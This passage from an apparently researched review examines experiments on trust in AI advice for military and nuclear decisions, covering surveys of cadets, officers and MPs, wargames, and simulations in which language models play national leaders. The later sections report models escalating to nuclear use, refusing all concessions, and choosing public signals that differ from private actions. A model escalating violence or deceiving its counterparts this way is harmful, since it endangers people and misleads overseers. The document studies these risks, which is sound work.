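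A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Skilled people are right at first more often, which gives wrong advice more chances to mislead them, but they are probably also surer of their answers and so harder to mislead. These opposite effects could cancel out, so the lack of a link between practice scores and errors in the regression does not rule out skill as an explanation for the gap.

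Education about AI specifically is a less convincing explanation. Cadets scored higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but the index was not significantly related to errors in the regression. Cadets also responded almost equally to AI and human advice. They seem to have been less willing to change their minds whether the advice came from an AI or a human, which could be due to confidence, skill or the kind of person West Point admits.

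The two groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public group, and they attended an American academy, while the public group came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI, but people's willingness to believe an AI might well have changed in that time. A fairer test would compare cadets with American students in the same year, or test the same cadets before and after a course on AI.

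Accidents show that trained crews can rely on automation too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite error from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

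### A little knowledge of AI

The public group in the West Point study came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, for which Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Five of the countries have nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and four do not (Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden). The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

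Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, and people who know a little to rely on it too much, because they feel they understand it but have not learned where it fails. They expected people who know a lot to fall in between. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it.

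The results broadly followed the curve. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with somewhat more relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If the same holds in the armed forces, a short introductory course could make officers more prone to automation bias than no course. But the survey only compared people who already differed in their knowledge, and who probably differed in many other ways too. It also had few respondents at the expert end. Only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions on how AI works, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

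The curve may also explain why the West Point regression found no link between AI background and errors. The regression tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a tendency that rises and then levels off or declines.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect civilians and military personnel to differ at recognising aircraft. The cadets' practice scores suggest that the two groups do differ, even when both learn the task from the same short guide. A nuclear warning task would depend far more on professional knowledge, so the gap could be larger.

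### Serving personnel and decisions to strike

Identifying aircraft involves no decision to kill anyone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study of a replica Israeli targeting system, comes closer to a nuclear decision in that respect. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found algorithm aversion in the study. Participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI system, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

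The West Point cadets, by contrast, treated AI and human advice almost alike. The stakes may explain the difference, since the Israeli participants preferred human intelligence most strongly when a strike would do the most harm to civilians. Neither group was more willing to follow a machine than a person. But a preference for human intelligence does not show that people would notice an AI's mistakes, because an officer who approves fewer of the strikes an AI recommends may be rejecting good recommendations as well as bad ones.

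The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* also found signs of people disregarding AI advice. Participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The study concluded that people working with an AI tool may not always give its data any weight, although most researchers assume they will.

These findings are hard to reconcile with early reports that Israeli operators spent only seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. If so, commanders' rules may shape reliance on AI more than the operator's psychology does. A survey that lets each participant decide freely would miss the effect of those rules.

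### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets are at the start of their careers, while advice in a nuclear crisis would reach generals and admirals. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers were much closer to that rank, and many future US generals and admirals come from the two colleges.

He used a conjoint experiment, a type of survey experiment that market researchers also use to find out which product features matter to buyers. Respondents rate several invented products, each described by a list of features that the researcher varies independently and at random. Over many ratings the other features balance out, so the researcher can estimate the effect of one feature by comparing the average rating of products that have it with the average rating of those that have an alternative.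 The difference is called the average marginal component effect.

Lushenko asked the officers to imagine the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong opponent. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The versions differed in nine features, including purpose, accuracy, degree of human control, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

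| Change in the technology | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

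The number of civilian deaths affected trust by far the most, lowering it by more than one step on the original scale. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia had adopted it too. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that had no accountable human in control.

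Lushenko interprets the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology for use by an army at war and received no advice from it. They also knew how many people it would kill and save, which nobody can know when deciding whether to believe a warning. Lushenko measured only the trust they reported, which may not predict whether people follow an AI's advice. In the West Point study, cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, but the public followed the AI's wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets.

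The sample was also small. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary of the research, reports nearly 100 usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. He describes the group as a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and not as representative of the armed forces.

A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a great deal to the mission. A study of cadets may therefore overestimate how readily a general would accept an AI's advice. The difference could come from age, experience or the kind of officer who stays in the service, so it is unclear whether today's cadets will become more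 sceptical as they rise in rank.

### Judging an opponent's automated launch system

The main nuclear study to test both officials and the public is about threats, not advice. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine will carry it out. Leaders may hesitate to act on a threat that would bring retaliation on their own country. If they have handed the decision to a computer, their hesitation can no longer stop the attack, so the opponent has more reason to give way.

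The researchers ran three survey experiments in Britain, two with members of the public (800 in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024) and one with 117 members of parliament in October 2024. All three described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version of the scenario, President Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the others, he threatens to answer any such attack with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries, and either keeps control of the launch or announces that an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft.

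In the first public survey, respondents put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automated than when Putin kept control. They also rated the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line was 20 per cent with automation and 10.9 per cent without it.

The wording may have inflated these differences, because respondents read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that statement from the second survey. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

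The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the launch was automated, and saw no significantly greater risk of an accident with automation. Yet their support for crossing the red line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, and may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they backed down if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

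Even with so few MPs, the study would probably have detected an effect on credibility as large as the public's. Each MP answered questions about all three versions, which makes comparisons more precise, and the study detected differences of only about 4 points between the vague threat and the explicit ones. But judging both explicit threats may have encouraged MPs to answer consistently. Members of the public saw only one of the two, so this difference in design could explain some of the contrast between the groups.

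These results do not measure reliance on an AI adviser. The respondents judged whether an enemy's machine would do what its owners had programmed it to do, whereas an officer with an AI adviser has to judge whether its assessment is true. The same person could easily believe that a Russian computer would launch and distrust a British computer that reported a Russian attack. The study does suggest how one judgement might affect the other in a crisis. A leader who thinks the other side has automated its response may feel less able to delay, and so may have less time to check their own systems' advice. No experiment has tested that combination.

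### When elites and the public differ

Political scientists have often compared elites with ordinary citizens in experiments on other subjects. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review by Joshua Kertzer of 162 experimental effects measured in both groups. In more than 98 per cent of cases, the effects did not differ in direction, and in almost 90 per cent they did not differ in size. This supports testing members of the public to find out whether a feature of a scenario raises or lowers support for a policy.

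Some of the agreement on the size of effects may be due to weak tests, because elite samples are usually small and a small sample can miss a real difference. Kertzer's review covers the effects of what people read in a scenario, not how often they take advice, so it is not evidence that elites and the public would launch nuclear weapons equally often.

Nuclear weapons may be an exception to the general pattern. Schwartz and Horowitz report that several studies have found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions, including one of German citizens and members of parliament. They think MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does, which would explain why automation did not make the Russian threat seem more credible to them. Knowledge could matter in the same way when an AI warns of an attack. An expert might notice that the warning does not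 fit how an adversary would be expected to strike, while a lay person has little to judge it by except the AI's record.

In the West Point study, whether advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to either cadets or civilians, so a researcher could have learned that from civilians alone. But the civilians changed their answers almost twice as often, and the adviser's testing record affected only the cadets. Studying only these civilians would have led researchers to overestimate how often cadets follow wrong advice, and to conclude wrongly that telling cadets about the adviser's testing record has no effect.

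### The people nobody has tested

None of these experiments chose participants for their role in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). West Point cadets become Army officers, but the Air Force and Navy operate American nuclear weapons and the Space Force runs the warning satellites. Some of Lushenko's war college students may have served in nuclear units, but he does not report their results separately. British MPs do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons; the prime minister does.

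Researchers have not tested the officers who assess missile warnings, the Strategic Command staff who would present options, or the senior officials who would join an emergency conference. Nor have they tested presidents or prime ministers, and they could at best approach former ones. Kahn and colleagues call for similar studies of non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers. There is even less evidence from other nuclear states. The public surveys included Russia, China, France and Britain, but nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with officers from those countries, or from India or Pakistan.

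Warning officers may respond differently from any group tested so far. They know their sensors well and have seen them produce errors, which should help them question an AI's assessment. But they also follow strict procedures and may expect blame if they ignore an alert that turns out to be real. Their training could therefore make them more or less likely than a West Point cadet to follow a false warning.

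These groups are small, so researchers would need to get more information from each person. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which measuring the same people repeatedly cut standard errors by 20 to 58 per cent compared with using separate groups. A cut of 30 per cent would roughly halve the number of participants needed. But officers who have seen one false nuclear warning in an experiment will probably suspect the next, so researchers would have to mix false warnings with real attacks and harmless events.

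## Group exercises and wargames with AI tools

Most of the experiments described so far tested people alone, but a president facing a missile warning would hear from officers, intelligence staff and ministers, some of whom would have seen the AI's assessment before he did. In a group, an adviser may pass on a machine's warning and leave out its caveats. Junior members may keep quiet when a general sounds certain, or one person's objection may stop a strike that the others would have accepted. If the group also faces an opponent who responds to its moves, a precaution such as putting bombers on alert can provoke the attack it was meant to guard against.

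Several group exercises have dealt with nuclear crises, but few gave players a working AI tool. Most exercises that included one were about conventional military planning.

### From Proud Prophet to experimental wargames

In 1983 the United States ran a wargame called Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Its final message read, "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." According to Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its players and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

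In a traditional wargame like this, the organisers set the starting situation and judge the results of each move, but players can try almost anything. This can expose consequences that planners have overlooked. But such games are slow and expensive to run, and each play produces only one ending, so nobody can tell from Proud Prophet how often other players with the same forces would have stopped in time.

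A tabletop exercise resembles a structured discussion. A facilitator presents a scenario in stages and asks participants what they would do. The organisers control the events and the questions, but not where the conversation goes. They seldom repeat the exercise often enough to compare results, and it usually produces a list of concerns and ideas.

Experimental wargames have simpler rules than traditional ones, so researchers can repeat them while varying one feature. Rautenbach expects the simpler rules to allow dozens or even hundreds more plays. He compares the method to chess, whose strict rules still leave players plenty of room for creativity.

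Rautenbach argues for the method first because other evidence is lacking, since the relevant AI systems are classified or do not exist yet. He calls nuclear decisions with AI "weakly structured" problems, in which people choose with incomplete information and no obviously right answer. A game with several turns can show how such a choice develops, which a questionnaire cannot. He adds that players behave more like real decision-makers because their choices have consequences in the game, but that claim needs evidence from outside the games.

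He admits that researchers must balance realism against clear results. A game simple enough to repeat a hundred times is less likely to produce a surprise like Proud Prophet's. Traditional games and tabletop exercises are therefore still useful for finding out what might go wrong, while experimental games are useful for estimating how much difference one feature makes.

### The cyber-nuclear wargame

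*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes one of the first experimental wargames with enough teams for a statistical comparison. Over two years, 580 people played it in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. The archive record, Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, gives the same totals. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

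Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 possible actions and explaining their strategy.

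The researchers gave some teams, chosen at random, a cyber weapon that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They also told some teams, again chosen at random, that Other State had the same kind of weapon against them, which made their own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) vulnerable.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used the cyber weapon in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
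|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. If the conditions were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did three with both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability. All of these teams were in the half of the sample that had the cyber weapon, which would very rarely happen by chance alone. But the difference between six teams and three is too small to show that the vulnerability discouraged nuclear use.

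Many theorists had predicted that a state with a vulnerable command system would strike early, before it lost the ability to strike. Schneider and colleagues found no sign of this. In surveys after the game, many players with only the vulnerability said that it had made them more cautious about nuclear use, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. These answers are the main evidence of caution, because the control teams did not use nuclear weapons either, so the vulnerability could not lower the rate of nuclear use any further.

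The researchers attribute the greater aggression of teams with the cyber weapon to overconfidence. Both handouts used nearly the same cautious wording, yet players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the enemy's. But the handout said that the weapon had a high probability of success, so players who relied on it were partly believing their briefing. The teams without the weapon provide better evidence of overconfidence, since a little over 30 per cent of them still planned a cyber attack on Other State's NC3 in the second scenario.

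None of the teams had an AI adviser, but some responded to the vulnerability by planning to automate their nuclear forces or to give lower-ranking commanders authority to launch in advance. If an enemy can cut the link between a leader and the missiles, the leader's orders may never arrive. Missiles that can launch without the link remain a threat, and announcing this may persuade the enemy that cutting the link is pointless. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" for this reason.

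Delegating or automating retaliation raises the risk of accidental war. One team delegated authority in the first scenario and told its commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. A cyber attack, or a breakdown that looked like one, could therefore have started a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues describe such plans as replacing uncertainty about the network with a perhaps misplaced certainty about automation. Their evidence is mainly individual plans, so it shows why players were tempted to automate but not how much the vulnerability raised the rate at which they did so.

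Groups sometimes restrained their members. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". Another proposed disabling the enemy's forces with the cyber weapon and then launching a nuclear strike, but the team refused. This restraint may not carry over to the United States, where advisers cannot overrule the president. The players had also chosen their roles among themselves and had no careers at stake. Collective decision-making bodies, such as those in India and Pakistan, might behave more like these teams.

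Every player in the game also received the same briefing, so nobody depended on an adviser for information, as people in real groups do. There was no opposing team, and nobody judged the results of a plan. The second scenario was the same whatever a team had done in the first. That made the teams easy to compare, but none of them had to deal with an enemy's response to an alert or a cyber attack.

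### Accepting AI that agrees

The European Leadership Network's three-round workshop, described earlier, brought AI into the group's discussion. Participants tended to trust AI output only when it agreed with them. Pogrebna and Paul quote one participant as saying, "It confirmed what we were already thinking."

This pattern can be reasonable. Suppose that a group is 90 per cent sure that a warning is false, and that its AI is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not an attack is under way. If the AI also classifies the warning as false, Bayes' rule raises the group's confidence to about 97 per cent. If the AI classifies it as real, the group's confidence should fall to about 69 per cent, so the group should still think the warning is probably false. The group makes a mistake if its confidence doesn't fall after such a disagreement, or if it never asks why the AI's assessment differs.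 Few groups in the workshop identified moments when a user would stop to ask about a model's assumptions, the limits of its data or how to detect an error.

Participants also thought that presentation could matter as much as content. The simulation showed predictions and warnings on dashboards with graphs, sliders and confidence intervals. The clarity of the dashboards made the output look credible even when the reasoning behind it was obscure. Several groups imagined that such a display could set the pace of a meeting, because people turn to whatever has just appeared on the screen.

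Hierarchy made errors harder to correct. Even these informal groups tended to defer to people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. Many groups argued openly, but participants widely agreed that reopening a provisional consensus felt socially difficult. An AI assessment that arrives early and matches the senior person's view could therefore end the discussion and keep it closed even if a better assessment arrives later. The workshop did not test this directly.

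Every group got the AI's warnings about bias in the third and last round, so practice or fatigue could explain any change in the groups' decisions. Pogrebna and Paul could have separated the effect of the warnings from those of practice and fatigue by giving the warnings to a random half of the groups in that round. They could also have added a round with the warnings but without the deepfakes and cyber disruption, to see whether the warnings help in an ordinary crisis.

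Much of the evidence also comes from what participants said afterwards, often about how real leaders might behave, which weakens the finding about selective trust. It is unclear which AI output participants were reacting to, because they talked about predictions and recommendations as well as the bias warnings, which made no recommendations. To measure selective trust, researchers would need to record each group's view, show the group AI output randomly chosen to agree or disagree with that view, and see how far the view moves.

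### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercises

An earlier tabletop exercise found more general distrust of machines. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, asked officials and AI researchers to advise the leader of one country in a crisis involving four fictional countries. Participants in the wider project included senior members of the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office.

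AI moved steadily closer to the nuclear decision over the rounds. At first, players considered adding AI to individual systems, and then they considered how to respond as an adversary did the same. Later, software merged the data streams and fed them to a decision support system, which an adversary could attack. In the last round, AI helped choose targets.

Players expressed more confidence in human sources of advice than in machines, but Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the difference. Some players argued that leaders learn how far to doubt human intelligence but have no comparable sense of an algorithm's errors. Others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Players also worried that an adversary could poison the data, which might cause leaders to distrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

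Although players distrusted the systems, they were willing to leave them running and use the crisis to measure their accuracy. Some were happy to test a system this way but uncomfortable about using it. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because advisers who have seen a screen showing a high risk of attack cannot easily discuss the crisis as if they hadn't, even if the system is officially only on trial.

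One AI researcher suggested a more practical distinction between treating the AI's output as a hypothesis and using it to verify one. In the first case, someone still has to check the output against other evidence, but in the second, people may take it as confirmation and stop looking. The same algorithm could therefore be fairly safe or dangerous, depending on how the group uses it. Players also judged tools by their purpose. They saw few problems with an algorithm for reducing casualties, but were much more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation.

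The mix of participants influenced the discussion. AI researchers questioned whether the fictional systems were realistic, which policy experts could not judge. Researchers used "explainability" to mean technical methods for examining a model, while officials often meant having an expert who could tell them how the model had reached its answer. Wehsener and colleagues think a group of decision-makers without AI expertise would probably have produced very different results, and a real emergency conference might well consist of such a group.

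Rautenbach cites an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology as a useful example of structured simulation, but says it was not specifically experimental wargaming. In Wehsener and colleagues' exercise, the AI's role grew each round as the story advanced, so either the larger role or the new events could have caused any change in players' views. The players also discussed imagined systems rather than using real ones.

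The institute held a larger workshop in April 2025, where about 60 officials, technical experts and others, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, discussed four hypothetical worlds with different levels of AI and human oversight. Afterwards, its chief executive, Philip Reiner, said that NC3 operators were reluctant to add powerful new tools because they did not trust them and doubted the quality of the data (Institute for Security and Technology, *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields*, 2025). He also expected AI to gradually enter many of their systems. If he is right on both points, officers may have to use tools they did not ask for and do not trust.

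In an Atlantic Council workshop, participants considered an imagined enemy attack in the Baltic with AI-enabled drones, and ranked possible responses by how likely they were to escalate the conflict. The resulting report concludes that the use of AI did not make a nuclear response more likely, and that the target, the damage and the casualties mattered instead. This is weak evidence about the effect of a leader's own AI adviser, which could influence how the leader sees the target, damage and casualties.

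### Human teams with working AI tools

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a nuclear wargame in which researchers randomly gave some human teams a live language model as an adviser. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had national security experts and language models play the same US–China crisis, so it tested the models as substitutes for the players rather than as advisers.

The US Air Force has tested working AI tools with military staff in non-nuclear games. In one wargame in Las Vegas, AI tools made a command staff's decision process seven times faster, according to Air Force figures reported by Breaking Defense, a defence news site. The Air Force developed the underlying AI framework itself. The speed figure also does not measure whether the decisions were better or whether staff noticed when the tools were wrong. In another Air Force experiment, six AI tools proposed courses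 of action for comparison with those of human planners. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

AI can also play the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame for NATO defence attachés that explored this role in an Arctic crisis. It concludes that a credible AI adversary needs transparent decision logic and a detailed account of its strategic objectives, and that future versions should reflect leadership, institutions and strategic culture. An AI opponent would be useful in experiments because it could face every team without a second group of players. But if it behaved unpredictably, researchers might mistake the effects of that behaviour for effects of the AI advice.

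The most useful template for an experiment on teams comes from civilian research. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups choose the best of several options while a language model follows their conversation. The model intervenes in how the group decides without supplying the answer, for instance to stop members settling on an early favourite before they have weighed the alternatives. It addresses members individually in some groups and all together in others. The same comparison would matter in a nuclear crisis, where an AI's warning might appear on a shared screen or reach the leader through one adviser.

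### A randomised experiment with teams

A nuclear version could give each team of five a warning of incoming missiles and 15 minutes to respond. Each player would have a role and some information that the others lacked:

- the head of government, who alone can order a strike
- the intelligence adviser, who sees the sensor readings and any outside assessment
- the military commander, who presents the options, including "do not launch" and "pause and verify"
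- the foreign minister, who receives messages from the other state
- the technical officer, who knows which sensors have failed recently

In a false alarm, no single player would know enough to be sure that the warning was wrong. The technical officer might know that a radar had produced phantom tracks the week before, while only the intelligence adviser knew that the warning relied on that radar. The team would have to put the two facts together.

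Researchers would randomly assign each team's intelligence adviser to receive no outside assessment, an assessment from an AI adviser, or the same assessment, word for word, from a human analyst. Every team would play one real attack, in which the assessment was right, and one false alarm, in which it was wrong. The order would be random, and teams would not learn either outcome until the end, so they could not judge the source by its first assessment. A later experiment could show the assessment to the whole team on a shared screen.

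A live language model might give each team different advice, so the main assessment should be scripted. Players could then question a live model about it. Researchers would use the same model version and instructions throughout and record every exchange. The opponent should also follow fixed rules, such as always dispersing its missiles if a team raises its nuclear alert. If teams played against each other instead, the two teams in each game would influence each other, so researchers would have to count them as one case.

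The main outcome would be the head of government's final estimate of the chance that the attack was real. Good advice should widen the gap between estimates for real attacks and false alarms, while blind trust in the adviser would raise the estimate for the false alarm. Researchers would also record the leader's order, but they could not score it as simply right or wrong, since a leader might believe a warning and still refuse to retaliate.

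Researchers could also study how the group reached its decision by checking whether the intelligence adviser passed on the assessment's caveats, whether anyone asked to see the sensor data, and how soon the leader stated a preference. Before and after the discussion, all five players would privately estimate the chance that the alarm was false. If three of them thought it was false but never said so, the group would have decided without hearing their doubts.

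The team has to be the unit of analysis, because its members influence one another. If a persuasive commander convinces four colleagues that the attack is real, their five answers are not five independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians correct for this with a formula:

effective sample size = number of people / [1 + (team size − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar the answers within a team are. It is zero if teammates' answers are no more alike than those of people on different teams, and one if teammates all give the same answer. With 100 teams of five and a ρ of 0.5, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. The leader's final estimate doesn't need this correction, but each team gives only one per crisis.

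Such an experiment would therefore need many people. In the earlier calculation, detecting a difference between launch rates of 20 and 9 per cent required about 160 people in each group. Here it would require 160 teams in each group, or 2,400 people across the three conditions. If the main outcome were the leader's estimate instead, about 64 teams per condition, or 960 people in total, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. Dropping the human analyst condition would reduce the total to 640, close to the 580 who played Schneider and colleagues' game, but researchers could not then tell whether teams were deferring to AI or to advice of any kind.

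## Language models as players in nuclear crisis games

Experiments with hundreds of human teams are slow and expensive, but a language model can play a crisis game hundreds of times in a few hours, so researchers have let models play the leaders. Some study the model's own behaviour to learn what it might advise if officers consulted it. Others use models in place of human participants, hoping to learn what people would do. Evidence for one purpose may be useless for the other. A model that recommends strikes far more often than any general would is a poor substitute for a general, but its tendency still matters if officers might consult it.

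### Eight nations run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models govern eight invented nations. Each nation was loosely based on a real country and had a colour for a name and a short account of its history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, the model running a nation wrote its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages to the other nations. A separate language model then summarised the consequences for the next day. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

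In each simulation, the same model ran all eight nations. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. Some simulations began quietly, and others began with an invasion or a cyber attack. All five models showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even after a quiet start. Escalation came in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons.

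No people played this game, so its results cannot show that models are more aggressive than human leaders. Rivera and colleagues also warn that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results. All five models are now obsolete, and the study matters mainly because later work builds on it.

The models in these simulations acted on their own, although the researchers thought governments were more likely to use them as advisers at first. They considered advisory use safer, but feared that people would come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought. Supporters of AI advisers point to their speed and lack of emotion. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), both may be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders often need to slow events down and see the situation as their opponent does.

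### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a much more detailed simulation, *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented states, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons, and State Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn had three phases:

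- In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
- In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move and rated its own confidence and the risk of miscalculation.
- In the decision phase, it chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could be different.

Each side had to commit itself before it saw the other's choices for that turn.

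The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The remaining ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne ranked the actions on a numerical scale but gave the models only the verbal descriptions.

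Nuclear-level moves were also subject to accidents, in which the program replaced the chosen move with one that was one to three steps higher. The probability of an accident was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

| Player | Limited nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
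|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| At least one side, share of games | 95% | 76% | Three occasions in all |

Each model's percentages cover 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice. Gemini's 7 per cent is therefore a single case, the only one in which a model chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two cases, both accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one and multiple tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to all-out war.

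The 95 per cent figure therefore refers to limited nuclear use, and it may be slightly too high even for that. It counts every move from a single tactical strike upwards, but two of the higher moves only threaten an attack on the enemy's homeland. A side that jumped straight to one of those threats would count as having used nuclear weapons even if it fired none. Panda and Reddie (2026) write in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, but in Payne's paper at least one side did so in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent.

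No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models and reached nuclear use in one of six appearances. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and reached nuclear use every time. The deadline scenarios also tended to have higher stakes. One included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

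### Training text, objectives or the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie attribute the models' readiness to escalate to their training data. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war early or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. What officials say in private about the limits of those threats rarely reaches the training data.

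This is plausible, but it does not easily explain why the three models behaved so differently, since their developers probably trained them on many of the same texts. Payne suspects that later training contributed, when developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. He thinks this may have given GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that weakened when defeat seemed certain. (Panda and Reddie instead describe his hypothesis as an explanation of why models escalate.) Payne cannot test this hypothesis without access to OpenAI's training records.

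In September 2026, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed that the cause of the escalation lay in the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the models set their own goals, and the crisis ended without war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. They then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended without war. Finally, they explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

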